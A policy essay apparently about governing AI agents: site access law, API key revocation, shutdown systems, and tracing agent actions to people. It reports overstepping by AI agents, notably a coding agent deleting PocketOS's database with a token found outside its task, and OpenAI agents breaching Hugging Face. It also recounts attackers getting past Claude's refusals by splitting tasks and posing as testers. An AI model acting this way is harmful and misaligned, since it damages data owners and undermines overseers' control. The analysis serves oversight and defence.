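The result depends in large part on the browser running on the customer's computer. A developer that ran the browser on its own servers would look more like Power Ventures and might lose. Calling the assistant a tool does not fully explain the result, because companies use tools too, and Perplexity's servers were sending this one its instructions.

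On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to FindLaw. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The judges limited their ruling to the evidence they had seen, so if Amazon can prove that accusation, the question of who accessed its site may still be open.

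### What the ruling means for users and other developers

The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant in other ways, including in tort. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves those customers, since the court identified them as the people who accessed the site. A shopper with a valid account has a good defense under *Van Buren*, because the account had access to the site when the agent used it, but the shopper may still have broken Amazon's terms.

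Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at how much a developer does to help its users. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up scarce concert tickets, even though RMG's customers may have been the ones running the software.

The ruling is hard to apply when an agent uses a site or account that nobody asked it to use. Comet's users asked it to shop on Amazon, but the office manager never asked her agent to use the joinery's account. If software cannot "access" a computer, and she did not mean to, it is hard to say who accessed it. The ruling helps OpenAI less in the lawsuits over Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

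### Blocking without a lawsuit

Amazon used a faster method against Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Constantin reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and began blocking the agent on the evening of September 20 after Meta declined. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating terms "to which our customers have agreed." The message also strengthens any later contract claim, because customers who have read it cannot say they did not know the rule.

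Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods," which it uses from secure storage. The block took effect without anyone having to settle that dispute, whereas Amazon had spent more than ten months in court against Perplexity and still had no order in force.

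### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on July 21, 2026, would take away some of this freedom to refuse. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the bill would give users the right to delegate their access to an agent, which could then shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as the user. Covered platforms would have to admit these agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms," and could not favor their own. The bill limits this duty to certain large online platforms, so a hardware wholesaler could probably still turn agents away.

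Companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before using the platforms' interfaces. They would owe their users duties such as following instructions, avoiding self-dealing and keeping auditable records. They could not use customers' data for advertising. The FTC could remove a provider from the register. A platform could also revoke a dangerous agent's access, but would have to report doing so to the FTC, which could review the decision.

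Agents would enter through a separate interface built for them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not cover agents that control a user's own browser, as Comet does, so it would not resolve Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

It also leaves most questions about liability open, including when an agent's actions legally bind the user and who pays when a properly registered agent does something its user never authorized. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected. The loss could fall on the traveler, the hotel, the booking platform or the agent's provider. Liability is also unsettled when hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into buying something. Registration would at least let the traveler identify the company that provided the agent.

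The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee and faces the same January deadline as the other AI bills in this Congress.

### Should a site be able to refuse agents?

Amazon has reasonable grounds to want control. An agent with a customer's password is a target for thieves, and a site that cannot tell software from people will struggle to investigate when something goes wrong. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Davis Wright Tremaine also says that forcing platforms to admit agents might give attackers more ways in.

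But Amazon also has a commercial motive. SiliconANGLE suggests that it could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising if software does the shopping, because targeted ads need people to look at the page. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* notes that Amazon is testing its own agent, "Buy for Me," which completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app. CX Network reports that eBay similarly excludes every automated agent except Google's from its shopping-cart pages. In the August ruling, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice."

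Requiring agents to identify themselves is easy to defend, because it places almost no burden on honest developers and helps everyone trace mistakes. Banning agents altogether is harder to defend, partly because those that identify themselves are the easiest to block, so a ban gives developers a reason to disguise theirs as people. Warner's bill would reverse that incentive by giving registered agents a right to access websites.

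I would still let smaller sites refuse agents, since the furniture firm can find another wholesaler. Shoppers and sellers have fewer alternatives to the largest platforms, which can also better afford to build secure access for agents. Requiring these platforms to admit agents that someone vouches for seems worth the added risk, provided they can cut off a dangerous agent immediately and argue about it afterward.

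### What terms of service need

A site can block an agent without knowing whose it is, but it has to recognize the agent first. Amazon's naming rule works only for agents that obey it, so sites also need technical ways to detect the others. To sue, the site needs a person or company that agreed to its terms, or one it can hold responsible under hacking or tort law.

If the furniture firm has dissolved, the wholesaler's contract claim is probably worthless, but the wholesaler can still close the firm's account and stop the orders for hinges. But if the agent can open accounts by itself, it may return the same day under another name, and the wholesaler would have to recognize it again.

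## What happens when a model provider cuts off an account?

The company that provides an agent's language model can stop the agent on every website at once by cutting off the account, because the agent's software needs the model's output at each step. A wholesaler that blocks the agent only keeps it off one website.

### How revoking a key stops an agent

Suppose the office manager asks the purchasing agent for four boxes of hinges. The agent's software sends the model provider a request that contains her instruction, a list of available tools, and an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. The provider's server looks up the account the key belongs to and checks that it is in good standing. The model replies with a first step, such as searching the wholesaler's site. The software runs the search and sends the results in a second request with the same key. Ordering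 the hinges might take fifteen requests, and the provider charges the account holder for each one.

*API revocation* means canceling the key, which the provider can do without access to the firm's computer. If the provider revokes the key after the ninth request, the tenth will produce an error message instead of another step. The software is still running on the firm's computer and still has the wholesaler's password and the card number, but it has no model to decide how to use them.

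Revocation can't undo what the agent has already done. It may also leave a task half done, for example when the agent has returned the wrong hinges but not yet ordered the right ones. And it doesn't stop programs the model wrote earlier if they run without it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social media platforms. Code like that can keep working after OpenAI closes the users' accounts.

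The account holder may not be the agent's operator. The company that sells the purchasing agent might pay for the model through one account for all 50,000 of its customers. Revoking that account's key because of what one agent did to the joinery would also cut off the other 49,999 customers, so the model provider would do better to ask the seller to cut off only the furniture firm. The seller has a reason to agree, because the warnings that API customers receive depend on violations across their entire account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

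### How providers find misuse

A provider's right to close an account comes from its contract with the customer, which includes a usage policy. OpenAI lists scams, deception and illegal content among common violations. It also closes accounts for sharing API keys inappropriately or getting around security restrictions, and it may temporarily suspend an account if someone seems to have broken into it. Anthropic's grounds include opening an account from a country it does not serve.

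Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company finds misuse through detection tools, its own enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The detection tools include classifiers, programs trained to recognize particular kinds of harmful request. Tips from other companies can be just as important. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for romance and investment scams. OpenAI began investigating the network after a lead from WhatsApp.

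A harmful request can look harmless by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of fraudulent dating apps on which Anthropic's model, Claude, played invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each conversation read like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the charges to users.

The joinery's case would be even harder to spot. The provider's records would show an agent finding a login in a spreadsheet and using it, and they would look the same if the two firms had agreed to share an account. The provider would probably have to rely on a complaint from the joinery, and the joinery may not know whose model the agent uses.

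When Anthropic finds suspicious activity, its investigators study what the user was doing and try to identify them. They can ban the account even if they never learn who the user is.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. These totals are a poor guide to the number of dangerous agents, because they include every kind of violation and one operation can use thousands of accounts. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 is more informative, though it covers only the cases with enough detail to analyze. OpenAI has counted networks instead of accounts, and disrupted and reported more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025.

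Misuse can continue for weeks before a provider stops it. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

### Appeals and reports to the authorities

Banned customers can appeal to the provider. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11%. In the previous six months it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3%. The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. These percentages don't measure how many bans were wrong, because few banned users appeal, and people who open accounts in bulk for fraud have little reason to.

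Some business customers complain that they never learned what they had done. In *Urgent Help*, a post on OpenAI's customer forum, an online retailer wrote that it had received only a generic "policy violation" message and that its business was at a standstill. A software developer in Kazakhstan wrote in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI had closed his organization's account on March 30, 2026, and rejected his appeal in less than a day without naming a violation.

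These accounts come only from the customers, who may have left something out. Providers also have a reason to be vague, since a detailed explanation would help a criminal avoid detection. But a firm that depends on agents cannot correct a problem the provider won't identify. A provider could reasonably tell an established business which rule is at issue and give it a few days to respond, unless the agent is putting somebody at immediate risk.

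In most cases, providers also decide for themselves whether to involve the police. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, and Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. Services have no similar general duty to report a customer's fraud or hacking. Anthropic's policy is to share what it finds with authorities and other companies "where appropriate."

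### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

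The hackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but each task looked legitimate on its own, and the hackers pretended to be security professionals running defensive tests. Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found.

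People were involved mainly when something needed approval. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and authorizing the attack. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

At its busiest, the hackers' software sent thousands of requests, several every second, and the sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation went. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier.

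Investigators who ban the first account immediately warn the hackers and may never find the other accounts, but if they wait, the attacks continue. Anthropic's approach was a compromise. It is hard to judge how well it worked because Anthropic does not say when the campaign began or how much the hackers did during those ten days. It also does not name any victims or publish technical traces that other security teams could compare with their own records.

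Anthropic could close the accounts without identifying a responsible principal, while an American court could hardly have made hackers working for the Chinese government stop. But closing the accounts did not recover any data. In one example, Claude had created an extra user account inside a victim's system so that the hackers could return, and Anthropic found evidence that they had handed their access to other teams. The victims had to remove that access themselves, which they could do only if they knew about it.

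### New accounts and other providers

A banned customer may come back through other accounts. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to one organization so it can act against them together, and it sometimes makes account holders prove their identity.

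Customers can also go to a competitor. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up using Claude Fable for cybersecurity work because of its safeguards. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which they thought had weaker protections. Some groups use several providers from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work, so one provider's ban may interrupt only one stage.

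Providers can limit this by warning each other, as Anthropic did about the dating apps. Requiring every provider to enforce every other provider's bans would be risky, because one mistaken decision could shut a customer out of the whole market. Without such a rule, the online retailer that lost its OpenAI account could at least try another company.

Stolen keys cause a different problem, because the provider's records identify the key's owner rather than the thief. Suppose a thief copies the furniture firm's key and uses it to attack a bank. The attack appears under the firm's name, and the firm receives the bill. Revoking the key is still the right response, but banning the firm would punish a victim. The provider can stop the requests without knowing who sent them, but it has to work out whether the firm did before it bans the firm.

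### OpenClaw and models without a key

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that turns a language model into a personal agent. It runs on the user's computer, where it can open files, run programs and send messages, and the user chooses which model it uses.

Many users connect OpenClaw to a model that a company such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers. In *Gemini API Access Restricted*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user described losing access to Google's Gemini models while using OpenClaw for coding and research. He suspected that the agent's automated requests had broken a rule he didn't know about, and he had waited about two weeks for an answer from Google. OpenClaw was still on his computer, and he could start it again by connecting another model.

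If he ran an open-weight model on his own machine, no company could revoke his access. His requests to the model would stay on his computer and would not need a provider's key or an account. The developer that published the model would not know he was using it and could not take back the files he had downloaded. It could release a safer version, but he would not have to install it.

Open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, but a group that wanted to repeat the espionage campaign would not need today's best model, because the hackers used one from 2025. If an open-weight model can now do the same work, the group would not need an Anthropic account. But criminals in the September report went to considerable trouble to use Claude, even stealing keys, which suggests that the difference in capability matters to them. Revoking accounts will probably be most useful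 for stopping misuse that only the newest closed models make possible, and only until open-weight models catch up.

### What a cloud host can shut down

An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, while a typical laptop has 16 or 32. Smaller models fit on a laptop but are less capable. Anyone who wants to use a large one usually has to rent computers from a cloud company or pay for access from a company that runs the model and can also revoke their key.

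A cloud company that rents out the computers can turn off the machine the model runs on, though it cannot revoke the model. It can also block the machine's internet connection, lock the stored files, and close the customer's account. Unlike revoking a key, turning off the machine also stops the agent's software and any programs it has scheduled. If the company copies the disk first, investigators can still examine the agent's instructions and logs.

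Hosts can also interrupt agents that use closed models. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report used ten servers on Amazon's cloud to search mobile apps for passwords and keys, and the dating apps ran partly on Google's cloud. Both operations therefore depended on a second company that could have interrupted them.

Hosts usually know less than model providers about what an agent is doing. A model provider processes every instruction and reply, while a host may see only a busy machine, its internet traffic and a monthly bill. The host often has to wait until someone the machine has attacked complains. Cutting off an account by mistake can also do more damage at a host, because the same account may contain a company's website and customer records.

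Shutting down the machine doesn't destroy copies of the files elsewhere, so the operator can start again with another host. An agent able to pay for its own computing might do this without an operator. If the agent runs on a computer in somebody's home, there is no host to shut it down. An internet provider could cut the connection or the police could seize the computer, but they would have to find it first.

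### When the developer runs the agent itself

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no outside provider could cut off their access to the model, because OpenAI was running its own model on its own systems. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" and had since expanded its checks (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research task that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) links the system to an earlier alert that had not led to the expected shutdown.

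OpenAI's Control Room stops jobs by a method that closely resembles API revocation. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring software sends Control Room the identification number of a job that should stop. The next time that job asks for the model's output, the server checks the job's permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because servers temporarily store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it controls until it is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, but OpenAI's customer services have separate shutdown arrangements.

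At two operations a second, an agent could complete another 70 operations in 35 seconds. But the Hugging Face agents had been loose for eleven days before OpenAI stopped them, so detecting them sooner would have helped far more than cutting them off faster.

The other weakness is that OpenAI decides when to stop its own research. An outside provider that bans a customer loses one account, but a developer that halts its own agents may delay its next product. OpenAI has at least sometimes been willing to do this. IT Brief New Zealand reports that after an internal model took actions its users had not authorized, the company withdrew access, added new tests and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before allowing restricted use again. Some legislators don't want to rely on that willingness. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, described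 growing efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

### What revocation needs

Revocation works only if the agent depends on a model that another company runs, and that company can connect the harm to a particular key. To do that, it may need to compare thousands of requests or hear from a victim. A victim like the joinery could report the harm more easily if the wholesaler's records identified the agent's developer, who would know which model provider to contact. The provider also needs staff who can cut off a paying customer at short notice and restore access quickly if they were wrong.

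Cutting off the account doesn't require a responsible principal, so it would still work after the furniture firm had dissolved. The provider may stop serving the agent even if nobody complains, because the firm's card will eventually expire and the bill will go unpaid. But if the manager had set the agent up with an open-weight model on an old computer in the workshop, there would be no provider to cancel a key or send a bill, and the agent could keep running until somebody unplugged the computer.

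## How is an agent's account traced to a person?

When the joinery complains about $9,000 of timber it never ordered, the wholesaler will find that the order was placed with the joinery's own login. The wholesaler can lock that account within minutes, but the joinery wants to know who used it.

### What a login proves

A successful login shows that a person or program had the right credential, such as a password or an API key, but not who used it or whether a human was involved. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, warns that API keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity." A bearer token is a string of characters that gives access to anyone who presents it.

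People also commonly share their own passwords with agents. If the office manager does this, the wholesaler's records will look the same whether she or the agent placed an order. The firm owes the money on an ordinary bill either way, but who placed the order matters a great deal to a prosecutor who has to prove what she intended, and to the joinery, whose name is on an order that neither it nor its own software placed.

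### From the order back to the office manager

The wholesaler's log contains the login, the time of the order, a delivery address and an IP address, which is the number that identifies an internet connection. If the timber went to the furniture firm's workshop, the delivery address identifies the firm. But an agent that copies or deletes files leaves no delivery address, so suppose the wholesaler has only the IP address.

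Public registries show that the address belongs to a cloud company. The cloud company's records show that the seller of the purchasing agent was renting a server there when the order came in. The exact time matters because cloud companies reassign addresses and several customers may share one.

The seller then has to work out which of its 50,000 customers was using the agent that contacted the wholesaler at that moment. If it kept good logs, it will find the furniture firm's agent, along with the manager's instruction, the rejected order and the search that turned up the spreadsheet. The model provider can also match the key the agent used to reach its language model to the firm's account, provided the firm has its own key. If the seller uses one key for all its customers, the provider can trace the agent only as far as the seller.

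The seller's customer file contains a name, an email address and a payment card. The manager could have typed any name, because many online services check only that the email address works and the payment goes through. The bank that issued the card has usually verified its customer under know-your-customer rules, and it may be the only company involved that has seen anyone's identity documents. But the card identifies only the firm, where eight people work. Finding out which of them instructed the agent requires the firm's records or their testimony.

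Different companies hold these records, and American law protects some of them more strongly than others.

| Record | Who holds it | What police usually need | What the joinery usually needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order log | Wholesaler | The wholesaler's consent or a subpoena | The wholesaler's consent or a subpoena |
| Customer using the IP address | Cloud company or internet provider | Subpoena | Subpoena |
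| Instructions to the agent | Agent's seller or model provider | Search warrant | A demand to the furniture firm in a lawsuit |
| Account holder's name and payment details | Agent's seller or model provider | Subpoena | Subpoena |
| Verified identity | Bank | Subpoena | Subpoena |

Prosecutors can usually issue a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, without a judge's approval. For a search warrant, a judge must find probable cause that the records contain evidence of a crime. Which one prosecutors need depends largely on the Stored Communications Act (1986), which protects the contents of customers' messages and files more strongly than their names and payment details. The act also generally bars covered providers from giving those contents to private litigants, so the joinery would have to demand the instructions from the furniture firm itself. Courts have not settled how far the act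 covers companies that run AI agents.

If the joinery doesn't know whom to sue, it can file a lawsuit against "John Doe" and ask the judge to allow subpoenas to identify the defendant. English courts can order a company innocently mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to name the wrongdoer. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU member state have been able to order a service provider in another to produce evidence for a criminal case within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

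Tracing is often slow because each company may be able to identify only the next one. If four companies each take 30 days to answer, the fourth will receive its request on day 90. If it deletes its logs after 90 days, it will have nothing left to hand over, and no general American law requires it to keep them longer. Police can make a provider preserve existing records while they obtain an order, but they first have to know which provider to ask.

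### The deletion of PocketOS's database

Even a complete trace may not show whether a person decided anything. On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage reservations.

The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened about 30 hours later in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test version of PocketOS's software when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the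 token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage volumes.

The deletion took a single request and nine seconds, and it also deleted the volume's backups. The next morning, customers arrived at car rental companies that could not see their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

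In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the request was authenticated and that Railway's system treated it exactly as it would a command from a person or an ordinary script. Judging by the request alone, PocketOS had chosen to delete its own database. The request would have looked much the same if Crane had sent it himself or a thief had sent it with a stolen token.

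The evidence that nobody ordered the deletion was in the coding session, where the agent received its task and issued its commands. Crane gives more attention to what he calls the agent's confession, in which it wrote "you never asked me to delete anything." This is weaker evidence than the session because the agent wrote it afterward, in reply to Crane's question, and such explanations can be wrong. Abdelwahab, from the other company, also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

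Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. If the dispute ever reached a court, the question of who was careless could depend on what Crane saw on the screen when he created the token, which the record of the deletion wouldn't show.

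According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that when AI companies said a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. PocketOS is a counterexample, if Crane's account is right. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its written rules but never went beyond the access it had. Investigators can tell these situations apart only if somebody has recorded the agent's instructions and permissions as well as its actions. Two industry coalitions asked NIST for similar recordkeeping, with durable logs that distinguish "human intent and agent execution," according to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

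Requiring a person to approve each important action would create a record of a human decision, but people stop reading the requests when there are too many. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one. If the office manager clicks "allow" sixty times a day, her next click is poor evidence that she made a decision. A few approvals for unusual actions, such as deleting a database, would be better evidence than hundreds for routine ones.

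### Delegated access

A site can distinguish an agent from its user by giving the agent its own credential. The usual method is OAuth, a standard many people have used to let one app see their calendar in another.

The office manager would log in to the wholesaler's site herself. The wholesaler would ask her whether the purchasing agent may place orders for the firm, and if she agreed, it would issue the agent a token. The agent would send the token with each order and would never need her password. The wholesaler could make the token expire after 30 days, and she could cancel it at any time without locking herself out. The wholesaler's log would show which orders came from the agent and which she placed herself.

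OAuth is already the main way to authorize agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Railway's service for agents works similarly. The customer logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent receives a short-lived token that it doesn't have to keep in a file.

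Traditional OAuth permissions can be crude, such as "place orders." A newer extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more precise ones, so the permission could include the firm's $600 weekly limit. A wholesaler that enforced the limit would know about it, so it could hardly claim that the agent had apparent authority to buy $2,400 of worktops.

An ordinary token works for anyone who copies it. A method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession reduces this risk by tying the token to a secret key held by the agent's software, so a thief needs both. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

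Delegated access would not have protected the joinery, however. The furniture firm's agent could have had its own valid token and still used the password in the spreadsheet when its own order failed. The PocketOS agent likewise used an old token it found, even though Railway offered safer methods. As long as a site accepts a password alone or an old key, an agent that finds one can act as somebody else. The wholesaler could fix this by asking for a code from the customer's phone whenever a login comes from an unfamiliar computer.

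### Signed requests and agent IDs

Delegated access works only if the user already has an account with the site. A site may also want to recognize agents that arrive without one. Software usually includes a name in its requests, and Amazon's terms require agents to do so, but any program can use any name.

A digital signature is much harder to fake. The company that runs an agent keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key on its website. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request, and the signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and a time limit. The site checks the signature against the public key. Someone who intercepts the request cannot use the signature on a different site or after it expires. OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent in 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has been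 working on a common method called Web Bot Auth.

A signature of this kind identifies the company running the service, not the customer. It would let the wholesaler identify the seller of the purchasing agent without going through the cloud company, but the seller would still have to look up which customer's agent it was.

Researchers have proposed identifiers that would go further. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that the company deploying an agent could attach an identifier to some of the agent's outputs, such as purchases. The identifier might reveal only that some agent was involved, or it might link the action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each *instance* of a system, such as one chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. The ID would also lead to information about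 the type of system, as a registration does for the aircraft model.

Identifying the instance matters because the furniture firm's agent and the other 49,999 may run on identical software. Chan and colleagues expect IDs to help investigators respond to incidents and act against only the agents causing harm. But an instance may exist for ten minutes, so somebody has to keep the record connecting it to a user long after the instance is gone. *Visibility into AI Agents* allows an "agent card" to include such details, and an ID could also carry safety certifications.

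*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which identify an agent within one organization's system, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The seller probably already has a local identifier for every agent. A stranger such as the joinery would need a global one, and a service that could match it to the seller's records.

These proposals have had limited adoption. According to Forkast's *What is agent identity*, nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by mid-2026. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, in which each public record lists the model and a linked human operator. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a senior U.S. intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had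 no unified system for establishing an agent's identity. McConvey's *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (2026) names several organizations trying to solve this problem, including GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords. NIST says FIDO's work on linking agents to their users is still in its early phases.

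### NIST's project and the Stop Rogue AI Act

Between February and April 2026, NIST asked for comments on agent identity. Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how companies could distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a user, limit its permissions and keep reliable logs. They asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. They also asked how a company could limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

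The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a conference talk on November 10. The notice still called the project "planned." NIST has meanwhile published blog posts, most recently *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

Booth and colleagues restricted the initial project to agents inside organizations, where companies have more control, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. That is a sensible place to begin, and it might have helped PocketOS, but it does little for the joinery or Hugging Face, which had to deal with somebody else's agent.

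Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents. The standards would explain how organizations can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one without relying on the vendor's word, and cut off an agent's access at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the standards would also cover logs that nobody can secretly alter.

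NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. The furniture firm could therefore ignore them, unless its software supplier adopted them to win government business and gave every customer the same features. The bill's supporters include GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and Infoblox, which sells tools for managing them. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting standards built on the domain name system. Such standards may well be good engineering, but both companies stand to gain from them. Like the other AI bills in this Congress, the bill will lapse in January unless it passes first.

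### Privacy, cost and dishonest operators

If an agent carried the same ID everywhere, websites could combine their records and learn what its user reads, buys and worries about. Someone might reasonably want an agent to research a disease or compare divorce lawyers without being identified. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. American law has long protected some anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

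Agents could use a different ID on each site. Only the issuer could connect these IDs to a user, and only a legal order could force it to do so. Hackers and governments would still want the issuer's records, so a better protection is to require IDs only where they are most useful. Chan thinks the case for them is strongest when AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people. An agent would then need an ID to buy timber but not to read about it.

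Most users can avoid the cost of running their own identity system because the company that sells them an agent can run one for them. An eight-person firm can't run its own, for example, but the seller of its purchasing agent can sign requests and issue IDs for all 50,000 customers. The burden would fall mainly on people who build their own agents, especially if large websites began to reject requests that weren't signed by a well-known company. NIST thinks the secure method also has to be the easy one for consumers, because otherwise they will keep handing over their passwords.

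The hardest objection to answer is that only honest operators will register. A criminal can leave requests unsigned or steal a credential from someone who has registered. Government guidance summarized by Enterprise Security Tech describes hijacked agents that approve payments while looking legitimate in audit logs.

Email authentication is a partial answer. Since 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their messages. Spammers can authenticate theirs too, but a sender with a stable identity can acquire a bad reputation, and the services can block unauthenticated messages. Websites could likewise give unsigned agents lower spending limits or slower access.

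This works less well for agents because an unsigned one can pass as a person. The wholesaler expects people to visit without signatures, and it may not be able to tell whether the office manager or software is controlling a browser. To catch every unsigned agent, it would have to make human visitors prove that they were human, so everyone would lose some privacy because of a few agents. That might be reasonable before a $9,000 order on credit, but it would be excessive for looking up the price of hinges.

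Voluntary IDs are still useful because many agents that cause harm belong to people who didn't intend any. Neither the furniture firm nor PocketOS had a reason to hide, and their agents would probably have carried IDs if the software had provided them by default.

### What tracing needs

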